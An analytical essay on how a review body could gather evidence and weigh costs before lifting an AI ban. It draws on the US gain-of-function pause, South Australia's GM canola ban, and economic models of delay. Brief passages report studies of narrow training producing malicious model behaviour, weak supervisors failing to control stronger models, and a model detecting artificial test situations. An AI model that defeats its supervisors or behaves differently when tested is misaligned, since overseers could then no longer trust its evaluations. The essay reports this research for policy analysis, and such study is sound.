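The US government tried to gather evidence about a restricted technology between 2014 and 2017, when it stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The controversy began in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, advised the journals to withhold details, then reversed itself. The virologists voluntarily suspended such work for about a year.

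In 2014 federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses. Still, on October 17 the White House paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that the pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy. Like the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, this one could end without anyone finding the work safe. Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and officials let a few influenza and MERS studies resume within months.

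The board had to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits, then recommend a policy. It unanimously approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* in May 2015, seven months before the draft assessment appeared, so it could not tailor the method to the results. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, $1.1 million for the 1,001-page assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

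Gryphon calculated the risk of an accident by multiplying three quantities. It estimated how often an infection would occur outside containment by breaking accidents down into chains of equipment failures and human mistakes. It then simulated how often the infection would grow into an outbreak that escaped local control, and how many people a global outbreak would harm. Where it was unsure of a figure, it ran the calculation many times with different values. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, who led the work, gave the relative chances of an infection from the laboratory:

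| Virus | Laboratory safety level | Chance of infection, relative to seasonal flu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal flu | 2 | 1 |
| Bird flu | 3 | 0.43 (mostly infections of wild birds) |
| Pandemic flu | 3 | 0.10 |
| SARS | 3 | 0.03 |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 |

Seasonal flu ranks worst partly because laboratories handle it with fewer precautions. The more important finding was that a flu strain that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits would pose less total risk than the 1918 flu, but this is little reassurance because that flu killed tens of millions of people.

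Gryphon also considered theft and sabotage. Because a thief might infect members of the public without anyone noticing, one such event every 50 to 200 years would be as dangerous as all the accidents. It also found that some coronavirus experiments were essential for developing vaccines and drugs, but that safer methods could replace others.

The assessment's main weakness was that it gave no absolute estimate of these risks. NIH had asked for one, but Gryphon supplied only comparisons because the data did not exist. Nobody knew, for example, how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, report that human error dominated the accident risk. In one scenario, a worker was about thirty times as likely to mishandle an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only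 one source of error rates from biological laboratories, for which they cite a study of bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took most of the other rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

Other people did publish absolute estimates, but these differed widely. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted tighter limits, calculated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, calculated that an infection from his own work would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times higher than Fouchier's figure. With so little data, the answer depended almost entirely on each side's assumptions about how reliable the data was.

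Outsiders had little time to check the assessment. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and examined only the chapter on accidents. The process was also less independent than it looked, because NIH, which funded much of the disputed research, commissioned the assessment and oversaw the contractor, Gryphon. Only people who did the research knew the details of how laboratories worked, so Gryphon interviewed no one else about them.

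The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (draft, May 2016) concluded that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight, namely work that could create a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It added that some studies should not go ahead at all. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017. The health department adopted its own rules on December 19, 2017, and the pause ended that day. NIH could then fund the most dangerous proposals only if the department had reviewed them and their benefits justified their risks.

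The pause produced a better procedure but did not fill the gap in the evidence. The draft recommendations had asked the government to consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande thought research and tracking could make real progress with $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of one NIH institute. The 2017 guidance did not take up the idea. Anyone who repeated the assessment would have faced most of the same gaps in the data.

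### Virus policy since 2025

The government replaced the 2017 rules with a broader policy in May 2024, but President Trump ordered a new one in May 2025, just before the 2024 policy took effect. His order suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the result could seriously harm society. A new review body must examine projects that might fall under the ban and recommend whether agencies should fund them. It also reports publicly once a year and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say the ban does not apply to their work.

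Reviewers cannot approve a project that falls under the ban, however valuable it is. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. In that review, officials must consider new risks and problems with implementation, but they do not have to consider whether a banned kind of experiment has turned out to be safer than they thought. They may loosen the policy, but they are not required to look for evidence that would justify doing so.

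The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review process, so any delay prolongs the restriction. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were to stay on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports stronger criticism from the American Society for Microbiology, which said that stopping such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

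Reviewers of an AI ban would start from a worse position than Gryphon did. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* notes that analysts can list the steps by which a laboratory accident becomes a pandemic and estimate each from past accidents and models of disease. Gryphon could also compare altered viruses with natural ones that people had studied for decades, but reviewers would have no such baseline for a superintelligent system.

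### Getting evidence without lifting the ban

A legislature can license a few laboratories to study banned systems on isolated computers, with inspectors present. This is the only remedy that produces direct evidence of the systems' risks. The licensees would probably be the companies that want the ban lifted, since few others have the staff and equipment. They would have reason to stop experiments that made the systems look dangerous and publish those that made them look safe, so the license should require them to register every experiment before it starts and report every result. It should also forbid commercial use, so that companies cannot use the license to get around the ban.

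Researchers can also infer what banned systems would do from weaker ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then an ordinary commercial model, to write insecure code. It then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. The experiment showed that narrow training can spoil a model's wider behavior, and it didn't require a superintelligent system. That year Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure how control weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model was far enough ahead to win about ten of eleven contests between them, the supervisor succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three. Success fell further as the gap widened.

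Trends across several generations of models are useful, but a system may behave differently once it can understand and defeat its supervisors. The virologists had a similar difficulty, and Casagrande called it impossible to predict from results in ferrets how a virus would spread in a city. I would give these trends some weight when reviewers consider raising a cap slightly, and very little when they consider ending a ban on systems far more capable than any in the data.

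If some countries have no ban, reviewers can compare outcomes there with outcomes in countries that do. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, economists quickly measured a rise in Italians' interest in tools for getting around the block. Comparison works best for frequent, local harms such as fraud, and fails for a disaster that crosses borders, because the countries with a ban would suffer too. Countries that reject a ban may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer companies able to build the systems. If every country obeyed a treaty banning the systems, reviewers would have no country without a ban to use for comparison.

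Reviewers can make better use of evidence if someone has specified in advance what would count. Otherwise, supporters and opponents of the ban can each dismiss unwelcome results as irrelevant. MIRI's proposed agreement takes a step in this direction by including tentative conditions for lifting restrictions. Anthropic's experience shows both the value and the limits of such criteria. The company had committed to stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards. Earlier that month, however, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude some threats from insiders. The change may have been sensible, but a company that writes its own criteria can always narrow them, so a law should give the review body control of the criteria.

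### When the research is itself the danger

To find out whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, virologists made a strain that was. Testing whether a superintelligent system would obey its developers would likewise require building one, and if it did not obey, the laboratory would contain what the ban was meant to prevent. Isolation helps, but it depends on the people who run the laboratory, and Gryphon's work suggests that people fail far more often than equipment does.

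Publishing research results can also be dangerous. Gryphon found little remaining risk in publishing methods for enhancing flu viruses, but only because scientists had already published most of them. If a licensed AI laboratory found a cheaper way to train a banned system, publishing the method would help anyone who wanted to evade the ban. Keeping it secret would protect the public, but would also stop outside scientists from checking it.

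Supporters of research reply that much of the useful work creates no new capability. Researchers can study the internal workings of permitted models, or deliberately build small models that behave badly, as Betley's team did. This is a good answer for most alignment research, but it does not cover experiments on the banned systems themselves.

The US health department's 2013 rules contained a helpful test, which allowed funding for work on a more transmissible H5N1 only if such a virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important of the department's criteria, because a virus that nature would never produce threatens nobody until a scientist makes it. The 2024 policy omitted it. An equivalent test for AI would allow researchers to study a dangerous system only if somebody else was likely to build one soon. But any laboratory that wanted a license could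 point to a rival abroad, so the review body should make that judgment with its intelligence sources, rather than leave it to the applicant.

It may be right never to run some systems, even as an experiment. In those cases, the law should not make lifting the ban depend on results that only running the system could provide. Legislators could instead accept indirect evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a design has certain limits. If they would not accept indirect evidence either, they have chosen a permanent ban, and reviewing the safety case every three years will not change that.

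### How much evidence a government needs

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should have before restricting AI. In a 2024 online article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do without it.

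Casper and colleagues answered in February 2025 that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, sudden disasters leave no evidence before they happen, and subtle harms are harder to measure than obvious ones. Much of the research also comes from the industry that regulation would affect. They noted that five of the seventeen authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not address the article's argument. They also pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research to delay regulation.

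Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as a duty to register models or report incidents, because these generate the missing evidence at fairly low cost. They list fifteen such measures. Critics call the measures burdensome or fear that they will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding ones, and that if the information later persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy has worked as intended.

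The two sides have since moved closer. In a revised argument published in *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani and nineteen colleagues also wanted governments to generate evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers. A month earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended greater transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. The two sides still differ over how long to delay heavier rules while gathering evidence.

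A ban on superintelligence is about as substantive as a rule can be, so both sides would want a lot of evidence before a government adopted one, although Casper and colleagues would not treat a lack of it as decisive. Once the ban exists, however, the standard that Bommasani and colleagues proposed would favor keeping the ban, because releasing a system that nobody can recall is at least as big a commitment as banning it. The ban's supporters could also use the delaying tactic that Casper and colleagues describe, by asking for more research at every review while the ban prevented anyone from doing it. A legislature can guard against this by requiring the government to pay for the research that reviewers say they need. If the government has not done so by the next review, its lawyers should not be able to cite the missing results as a reason to keep the ban.

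### Powers to obtain the evidence

Reviewers need the power to demand documents from developers and from the agency that enforces the ban. This power is less useful if the documents do not exist. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting product dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer might find what they wrote. The law should therefore require developers to record their risk assessments and incidents. It could also bar the use of those records in private lawsuits, so that developers write more candidly, but this would deprive injured people of evidence. I would limit that protection to reports of near misses, where nobody has been hurt. The US aviation system for reporting mistakes without blame, which Ritterson and Casagrande recommend as a model, is a reasonable precedent.

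Reviewers need access to the models as well as to documents. Ordinary users see only a model's answers, which are not enough evidence if the model detects tests and may behave differently in them. In September 2025 Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented a situation as artificial. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outside testers could do such an experiment only with access to the model's internal workings. Companies will fear theft, so testers should work on company premises or in a secure government facility and take away only their results. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and technical access from developers of general-purpose models, but it also enforces the rules, so an independent review body would need its own powers to demand both.

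Some members and staff also need security clearances, mainly to judge evasion and development abroad. The 2026 virus policy lets intelligence agencies share information with the review body but doesn't require them to. An agency that favored the ban could tell reviewers only about signs of danger. Reviewers should be able to request the underlying reports and hear analysts who disagree. They should also publish how far their conclusion depends on secret evidence, because otherwise neither supporters nor opponents of the ban could tell whether it was well founded.

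Employees may know about a dangerous experiment or a suppressed result long before any document reaches a reviewer. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in early 2025 and found that only China and the European Union had whistleblower protections of the kind they recommend. In September 2025, California passed a law protecting certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. A law governing a review body should let people report directly to that body and should override confidentiality agreements. It should cover staff of the enforcement agency as well as those of companies, because reviewers need to hear from an official who thinks the agency is exaggerating a danger to protect its budget as much as from an engineer who thinks a company is hiding one.

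## Reporting the benefits a restriction has cost

Even reviewers with full power to investigate danger will hear little about forgone benefits unless the law requires them to look. People harmed because reviewers lifted an AI ban too early can be identified, but if reviewers keep a ban too long, a patient may die of a disease that a banned system would have helped to cure, and no record will attribute the death to the ban.

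In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people will send money for an operation to save a particular six-year-old girl, but few will shed a tear if hospitals run down for lack of taxes and slightly more patients die. Officials face the same imbalance. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey of the FDA a medal in 1962 for keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Officials rarely get medals for approving a good drug a year early, because the people it saves cannot tell that they would otherwise have died. A duty to report a restriction's forgone benefits at least requires someone to estimate the loss and sign the estimate.

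Such a duty could also bias the review against the restriction. An economist can multiply a gain per patient by the number of patients, but there is no comparable data for a disaster that has never happened. Gryphon, for example, could not estimate the absolute risk of a laboratory pandemic. If a report lists $300 billion in lost benefits and an "unknown" risk, many readers will treat the risk as zero. The benefit estimates may be poor too, since the people who know most about a banned product are often those who hope to sell it. And sometimes there is little to report. When New York examined facial recognition in schools, it found that nobody had shown much benefit.

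South Australia's ban on genetically modified (GM) crops provides a partial test of these arguments. An economist estimated what the ban had cost, parliament then lifted most of it, and farmers' later choices show how accurate the estimate was.

### South Australia's ban on modified crops

Australia's federal regulator approved two types of GM canola, an oilseed crop, in 2003. It had found that they posed no more risk to health or the environment than ordinary canola, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Snapshot of Genetically Modified (GM) Canola in Australia* (2025). The states could still ban GM crops for trade or marketing reasons, and most did. By 2010 South Australia was the only mainland state where farmers still couldn't grow GM canola. Its Labor government kept renewing the ban, and in late 2017 parliament extended it to 2025.

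The Liberal Party promised an independent review and won the election of March 2018. That September the new minister for primary industries, Tim Whetstone, appointed Kym Anderson, an emeritus professor of economics at the University of Adelaide, to lead it. Its stated aim was to evaluate the ban's benefits and costs to the state's economy and farm industries. The announcement, preserved in AgroPages' *Globally recognised agriculture policy analyst to lead independent review of GM Moratorium* (2018), also attacked Labor for extending the ban without assessing it, so Anderson almost certainly knew which answer the minister expected.

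Under the terms of reference, Anderson had to assess whether keeping the ban would maximize the state's economy and the returns to its farmers and food producers. He had to examine any market benefits of the ban, how many trading partners and food companies knew about it, and whether farmers could keep those benefits by separating GM from other crops. He also had to identify useful new crops that might arrive before 2025 and, where possible, quantify the effects of keeping, modifying or removing the ban. The terms excluded health, safety and the environment because federal agencies dealt with them. Anderson therefore never had to weigh farmers' income against a possible disaster, which is the hardest part of reviewing an AI ban.

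In *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, Anderson (2019) estimated what would have happened without the ban by comparing the state's most common canola with Roundup Ready, a GM type that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. He counted only the income and costs that would differ between them.

| Per hectare, in Australian dollars | Ordinary canola | GM canola |
| --- | --- | --- |
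| Price per tonne | 526 | 500 |
| Yield in tonnes | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Income | 710 | 750 |
| Costs that differ (seed, license fee, weed control, freight, research levy) | 207 | 208 |
| Income minus those costs | 504 | 542 |

The GM crop's advantage was A$38 per hectare. Anderson assumed that farmers would have switched 10% of the state's canola to it over five years and then stopped, as farmers in New South Wales and Victoria had. At 225,000 hectares of canola a year, they would have planted a total of 292,500 hectares of the GM crop over the fifteen seasons from 2004 to 2018, for an estimated total loss of A$11 million. For a higher estimate, he lowered the ordinary yield to 1.20 tonnes per hectare, the state's average since 2004, which raised the GM crop's advantage to A$113 per hectare and the loss to A$33 million.

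The higher estimate is hard to defend. It compares a local average yield going back to 2004 with a recent GM yield that Anderson derived from national figures and Victorian trials, so part of the gap comes from differences in time and place rather than the crop. Anderson called the assumption "more-realistic" in one passage and an upper bound in another. Yet in his formal finding he wrote that the ban had cost farmers "up to $33 million" and left out the lower estimate of A$11 million.

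Officials and an industry body soon dropped the qualification from the larger figure as well. Tim Whetstone's *Independent GM Moratorium report released* opens with a cost of "at least $33 million", although further down it correctly gives the figure as a maximum. The minister later told the lower house that "over $30 million was a burden" on grain growers, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Genetically Modified Crops Moratorium*. His department, PIRSA, gave the cost as "approximately $33 million" in *Reviews and consultation of GM crops*, and the industry body CropLife Australia's *Independent GM report confirms SA moratorium has cost farmers* (2019) also gave that figure without a range. InDaily's *Moratorium on GM crops costs SA farmers millions, review finds* gave both ends of the range, which the news site calculated as A$733,333 to A$2.2 million a year. Even the top of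 that range is about 0.04% of the value of the state's farm output.

### Premiums, forecasts and the count of submissions

Supporters of the ban said that it earned farmers a better price. Officials had told a parliamentary committee that ordinary canola sold for A$30 to A$35 a tonne more than GM canola in states that allowed both. But farmers in those states earned this premium without a ban, so the ban did not create it. Anderson compared South Australia with its neighbors and found that its wheat, barley and canola had sold for no more than theirs since 2012. The price data came from a single study submitted to the review, but export figures supported the finding. The European Union, where many buyers avoid GM food, took 72% of South Australia's canola exports, only one to three percentage points more than it took from the two biggest exporting states. The exception was Kangaroo Island,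 where some farmers sold GM-free grain to Japan at a high price.

This was probably the most useful result of the review. Reviewers who must report forgone benefits also have to examine the benefits that supporters claim for a restriction, and here the main claim mostly failed.

Anderson left several effects unpriced, some favoring the restriction and others favoring its removal. He mentioned but did not price the option of staying GM-free, or the satisfaction of people who object to GM crops on principle. He also left out research money that had gone to other states and, because of his terms of reference, any environmental gain from using fewer farm chemicals.

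Anderson's forecasts can now be compared with what farmers planted. He had assumed, on industry advice, that GM varieties would never exceed 10% of the state's canola. Viterra, the state's main grain handler, reports in its *Planting survey results* that they made up 46% of the canola planted by growers who answered its survey for the 2024/25 season. The results include some sites in Victoria. At Anderson's figure of A$38 per hectare, that share would raise the yearly loss from A$1 million to about A$4.7 million. He was too optimistic about a new canola rich in omega-3 oil, which its developer hoped to sell from 2019. He thought it could raise the cost of keeping the ban until 2025 from A$5 million to as much as A$53 million, but the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator reported in December 2025 that nobody was growing it commercially.

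An earlier forecast, by contrast, had been too high. In 2007, consultants told the Australian government that GM canola would cover 80% of the crop within eight years, but a decade later it covered about 10% in Victoria and New South Wales. Industry forecasts were unreliable, as critics of the duty would expect, but they were not always inflated. People in the industry were far too cautious about a product that farmers could already buy across the border, while the company with a new product to sell was too hopeful.

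The sharpest criticism of the review came from John Paull, an environmental scientist at the University of Tasmania who edits a journal on organic farming. Anderson's report says that most submissions favored ending the ban immediately. Paull's *A Review of the Independent Review* (2019) called this false because 78% favored keeping the ban. Both used the same figures for the 216 submissions, 150 of which were nearly identical statements copied from a campaign website. Anderson set these aside, and about 59% of the other 66 wanted the ban removed. Paull is right that the finding is false as worded, although Anderson gives the breakdown just before it. Whetstone's press release more accurately referred to a majority of the submissions that had not come from a campaign.

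Paull also objected that Anderson had argued for GM crops for two decades and so was not independent. That was a fair complaint about the appointment, but it matters less for the cost estimate because Anderson published his assumptions and anyone can change them. Paull's point about contamination deserved more weight than Anderson gave it. An organic farm in Western Australia lost its certification and A$85,000 after GM canola spread from a neighbor's land, and the court case cost about A$2 million. Such losses are small compared with the whole industry's gains, but they fall on a few people who did not choose to grow the crop.

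### How the ban ended

The review did not persuade parliament. The upper house had set up its own committee, which could not agree on whether to lift the ban (Parliament of South Australia, *Select Committee on Moratorium on the Cultivation of Genetically Modified Crops*, 2019). The government then tried to lift it on the mainland by regulation, but the upper house struck down the regulation in late 2019 and rejected a hurried bill in December. The government reissued the regulation, and the upper house struck it down again in March 2020 by 10 votes to 7. In that debate, a minister promised to keep reissuing the regulation until a law passed (Parliament of South Australia, *Genetically Modified Crops*, 2020). Farmers who planted GM seed in the meantime risked fines of up to A$200,000 if the ban came back, and their association warned them to be careful.

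The deadlock ended in late April 2020, when Labor, by then in opposition, dropped its resistance. In return, local councils got six months to apply to stay GM-free, though the minister would decide. Mark Parnell of the Greens called this a sellout in the May 12 debate (Parliament of South Australia, *Legislative Council*, 2020). The bill became law soon afterward. InDaily (2021) reported that eleven councils applied, an advisory committee rejected them all, and farmers could plant GM crops in 2021.

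Kangaroo Island kept its ban. The island's farm association had supported keeping the ban for the time being, but it also wanted to keep the 2025 expiry date because its members hoped to use GM pasture grasses later. It complained that the bill would leave the island GM-free until parliament passed another law. The ban was still in force in December 2025.

South Australia is a weak test of the argument about invisible victims, because its grain farmers could see the banned crops growing in neighbouring Victoria and had an association to lobby for them. Patients who need a drug that nobody has invented can't see what they are missing and have no such association.

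### Counting what an AI ban costs

Anderson's method applies to AI too, but the world without a ban is harder to describe. Reviewers have to compare a future with only permitted tool AI to one that also has the banned systems, and count only the difference. Suppose all AI together would save 100,000 lives a year through better diagnosis and treatment, and permitted tools alone would save 70,000 of them. The loss from the ban is then 30,000 lives a year. Blaming the ban for all 100,000 would count the tools' benefits as lost when patients still receive them, and the ban deserves no credit for the 70,000 because people would have had the tools anyway.

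Some benefits clearly do not need the banned systems. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists more than 200 million predicted structures, and it cannot do much else. A system that could run a whole research program without human direction, by contrast, would probably fall under most proposed bans. The hardest cases lie in between. A banned system might find a promising drug faster than a permitted tool could, but the drug would still need years of trials in people. If the system would save one year of laboratory work and the trials take eight years either way, the ban delays the drug by about one year.

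Reviewers should describe tool AI as it would develop under the ban. Anderson noted that breeders had developed good non-GM canola partly because the states had banned GM varieties, so the bans cost less than anyone could have predicted in 2003. An AI ban could likewise push money and talent into permitted tools. But it could also slow the development of those tools, since many companies build specialized products on top of general models. Reviewers should count this loss only once, either as slower progress in the tools or as a forgone benefit of the banned systems.

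Three other kinds of double counting are easy to miss:

- **Payments.** Anderson subtracted the GM seed company's license fee from the farmers' gains and reported it separately. If a hospital would pay $10 million for a system that saves it $15 million, the hospital gains $5 million, and the developer gains only its profit on the sale.
- **Overlapping totals.** A forecast that AI would raise national income by some percentage usually includes savings in health care, so reviewers cannot add those savings again.
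- **Repeated reviews.** A cure that arrives ten years late costs patients ten years of treatment. If each annual review charges the ban with the cure's entire future value, ten reviews will count it ten times.

Anderson could use yields and prices from neighboring states, but reviewers of a worldwide AI ban will have no country without the ban to compare with. They can still depend less on developers by asking likely buyers, such as hospitals and insurers, what they would use and what they would pay. Each panel should also begin by comparing the last panel's forecast with what happened. In South Australia, that comparison would have exposed the error in the 10% assumption within a few years.

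### The break-even calculation

Once reviewers have estimated the forgone benefits, they can compare them with the protection the restriction provides. Let B be the benefits lost during one more year of restriction, L the loss if the disaster happens, and d the reduction in the probability of disaster that the extra year brings. The year's expected protection is d × L, so the extra year is worthwhile when d × L is greater than B. The break-even probability is the value of d at which d × L equals B, which is B ÷ L.

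Suppose a ban costs the world $300 billion a year and the disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, or about nine years of the world's economic output. The break-even probability is $300 billion ÷ $1,000 trillion, which is 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000. Another year of the ban is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than that. The answer changes in proportion to either figure:

| Yearly forgone benefits | Loss of $100 trillion | Loss of $1,000 trillion | Loss of $10,000 trillion |
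| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| $300 billion | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| $3 trillion | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

d is the amount by which another year of the ban would reduce the probability of disaster, not the probability itself. Suppose releasing a system today would carry a 10% risk. If the risk would still be 10% after another year of the ban, d is zero, because the year only postpones the risk. If safety research would bring the risk down to 9.9%, d is 0.1 percentage points, more than three times the break-even figure.

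Other countries' actions also affect d, since a ban in one country may only delay the systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model of AI pauses in which a leader that stops alone has about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. That result mostly reflects an assumption, because the model is fitted to a rival that needs a year to catch up.

A loss of $1,000 trillion spread over eight billion people is $125,000 per person. American regulators value a single life at more than $10 million. If reviewers used the American figure for patients who died because of the ban and $125,000 for people a disaster would kill, their break-even probability would be about a hundred times too high.

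Counting lives directly avoids this mistake. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, and the disaster would kill everyone, another year of the ban saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold is 0.08 percentage points. Both thresholds ignore future generations, and counting those generations would make the thresholds far lower.

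#### Knowledge and irreversible harm

Waiting is worth more when people learn something from it. Suppose lifting a ban would bring total benefits of $10 trillion if the systems are safe and a loss of $1,000 trillion if they are not, and reviewers put the chance that they are unsafe at 0.5%. Lifting the ban now has an expected value of about $5 trillion. Now suppose reviewers could learn for certain whether the systems are safe from one more year of research, at a cost of $0.3 trillion in forgone benefits. They could then lift the ban only if the systems were safe, so waiting would have an expected value of about $9.7 trillion. If they would learn nothing from the extra year, waiting would waste $0.3 trillion.

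Opponents of a ban should want this research too. If there were a 2% chance that the systems are unsafe, lifting the ban now would have an expected loss of about $10 trillion, and sensible reviewers would refuse to lift it. With the research, there is a 98% chance that they could lift it a year later. A ban with funded research is therefore worth more to both supporters and opponents than a ban without it.

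The case for release is weaker when the harm would be irreversible. If a company can withdraw a system as soon as problems appear, L is only the damage done before the withdrawal, and the release itself provides evidence. If nobody can withdraw the system, releasing it also gives up the chance to act on anything learned later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this lost flexibility is a loss in its own right.

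### What economic models of delay conclude

Economists' more elaborate versions of this comparison reach very different conclusions. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a planner deciding how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. The answer depends mainly on how much extra income is worth to people who are already comfortable. If its value declines slowly as income grows, the planner may run the AI for decades and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it declines faster, the planner accepts far less risk. But if AI also lengthens people's lives, the acceptable risk rises sharply again, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

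In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study misuse rather than extinction. In their model, society learns about the dangers over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption, because more is at stake while people are still learning. The model supports gradually loosening restrictions more than a permanent ban.

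The result depends on people learning while they wait. Gans (2024) also asks how quickly society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and emphasizes how people learn about them. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it, and without that learning, only very worried people should want one. If regulators learn mostly by watching AI in use, a pause delays the knowledge along with the benefits. This argument is persuasive for harms such as fraud, where early cases are limited and people can correct mistakes, but much less so for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

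Bostrom's paper is the most favorable to moving fast. It considers only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is more than 40. This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

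Once Bostrom's model allows for safety progress, waiting is often the best choice, usually for no more than a few years. Very fast progress requires only a short delay because the risk soon falls, while very slow progress also favors launching early because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest when progress is between these extremes. If the starting risk is extremely high and research makes no difference, the best choice is never to launch. Giving less weight to the distant future generally lengthens the delay, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better. Bostrom prefers to build the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

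A short delay may do less harm than such a model suggests. If people have 40 years left on average, a constant death rate would be 2.5% a year, about three times the current worldwide rate. A model that used this rate would overstate deaths in the first few years of a pause. The 97% figure also depends on counting a small chance of an enormously long life as a fair exchange for the years people already expect. Many people would refuse that exchange, although Bostrom's later models allow for this. The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves for separate work. Anyone who counts them will accept much longer delays. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

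Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how a company could use a delay. The company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the development of stronger models. In the model, if development proceeds at full speed, the probability that people lose control of AI is 75%. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, finishing no more than a year late, the probability falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

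The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. The improvement also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the research is more productive, seven and a half months of it is enough to meet the same limits on monthly risk and delay, and customers lose about 4%. If it is much less productive, no policy can meet both limits. Gan also separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of running existing ones. A pause stops the stronger model but leaves the existing ones in use, so reviewers who assume a ban removes all of the risk will overestimate d.

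These models differ most in their assumptions about whether future people count, how much longer and better life could become, and what people would learn by waiting. More data on AI would help with the last question, and perhaps a little with estimating the benefits, but no data can settle whether future people count. A panel that based its recommended verdict on one of these models would be making that moral choice for the legislature.

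### Publishing the figure in place of a verdict

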